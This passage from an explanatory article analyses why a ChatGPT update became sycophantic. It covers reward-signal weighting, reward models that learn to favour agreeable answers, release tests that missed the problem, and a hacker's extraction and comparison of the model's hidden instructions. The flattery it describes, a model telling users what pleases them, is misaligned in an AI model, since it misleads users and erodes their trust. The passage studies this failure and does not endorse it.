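But a biased signal does little harm if it has little weight. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.4. If they make up 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.2, even though the human model is equally wrong in both cases. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings and how much from the way OpenAI combined them with the other signals.

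A reward model can learn to reward agreement even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits annotators' choices perfectly, if the annotators consistently prefer agreeable answers. When the formula fails, the error can also reduce the reward for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which people's choices lean towards one kind of answer but the fitted reward is higher, on average, for the other kind.

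OpenAI's release process then failed to stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because its other tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. The user trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so it was likely to miss the same problem.

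The hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared the instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found changes that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions as a quick fix, so the changes don't show that the old version caused the problem.

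Misreading users' ratings probably explains why the new signal favoured flattery, but not why that signal outweighed the others or why the update reached the public. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and it hasn't reported retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which could separate the causes. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be better evidence of what is good for people than an immediate rating, but someone can be satisfied for months with an assistant that never corrects them.
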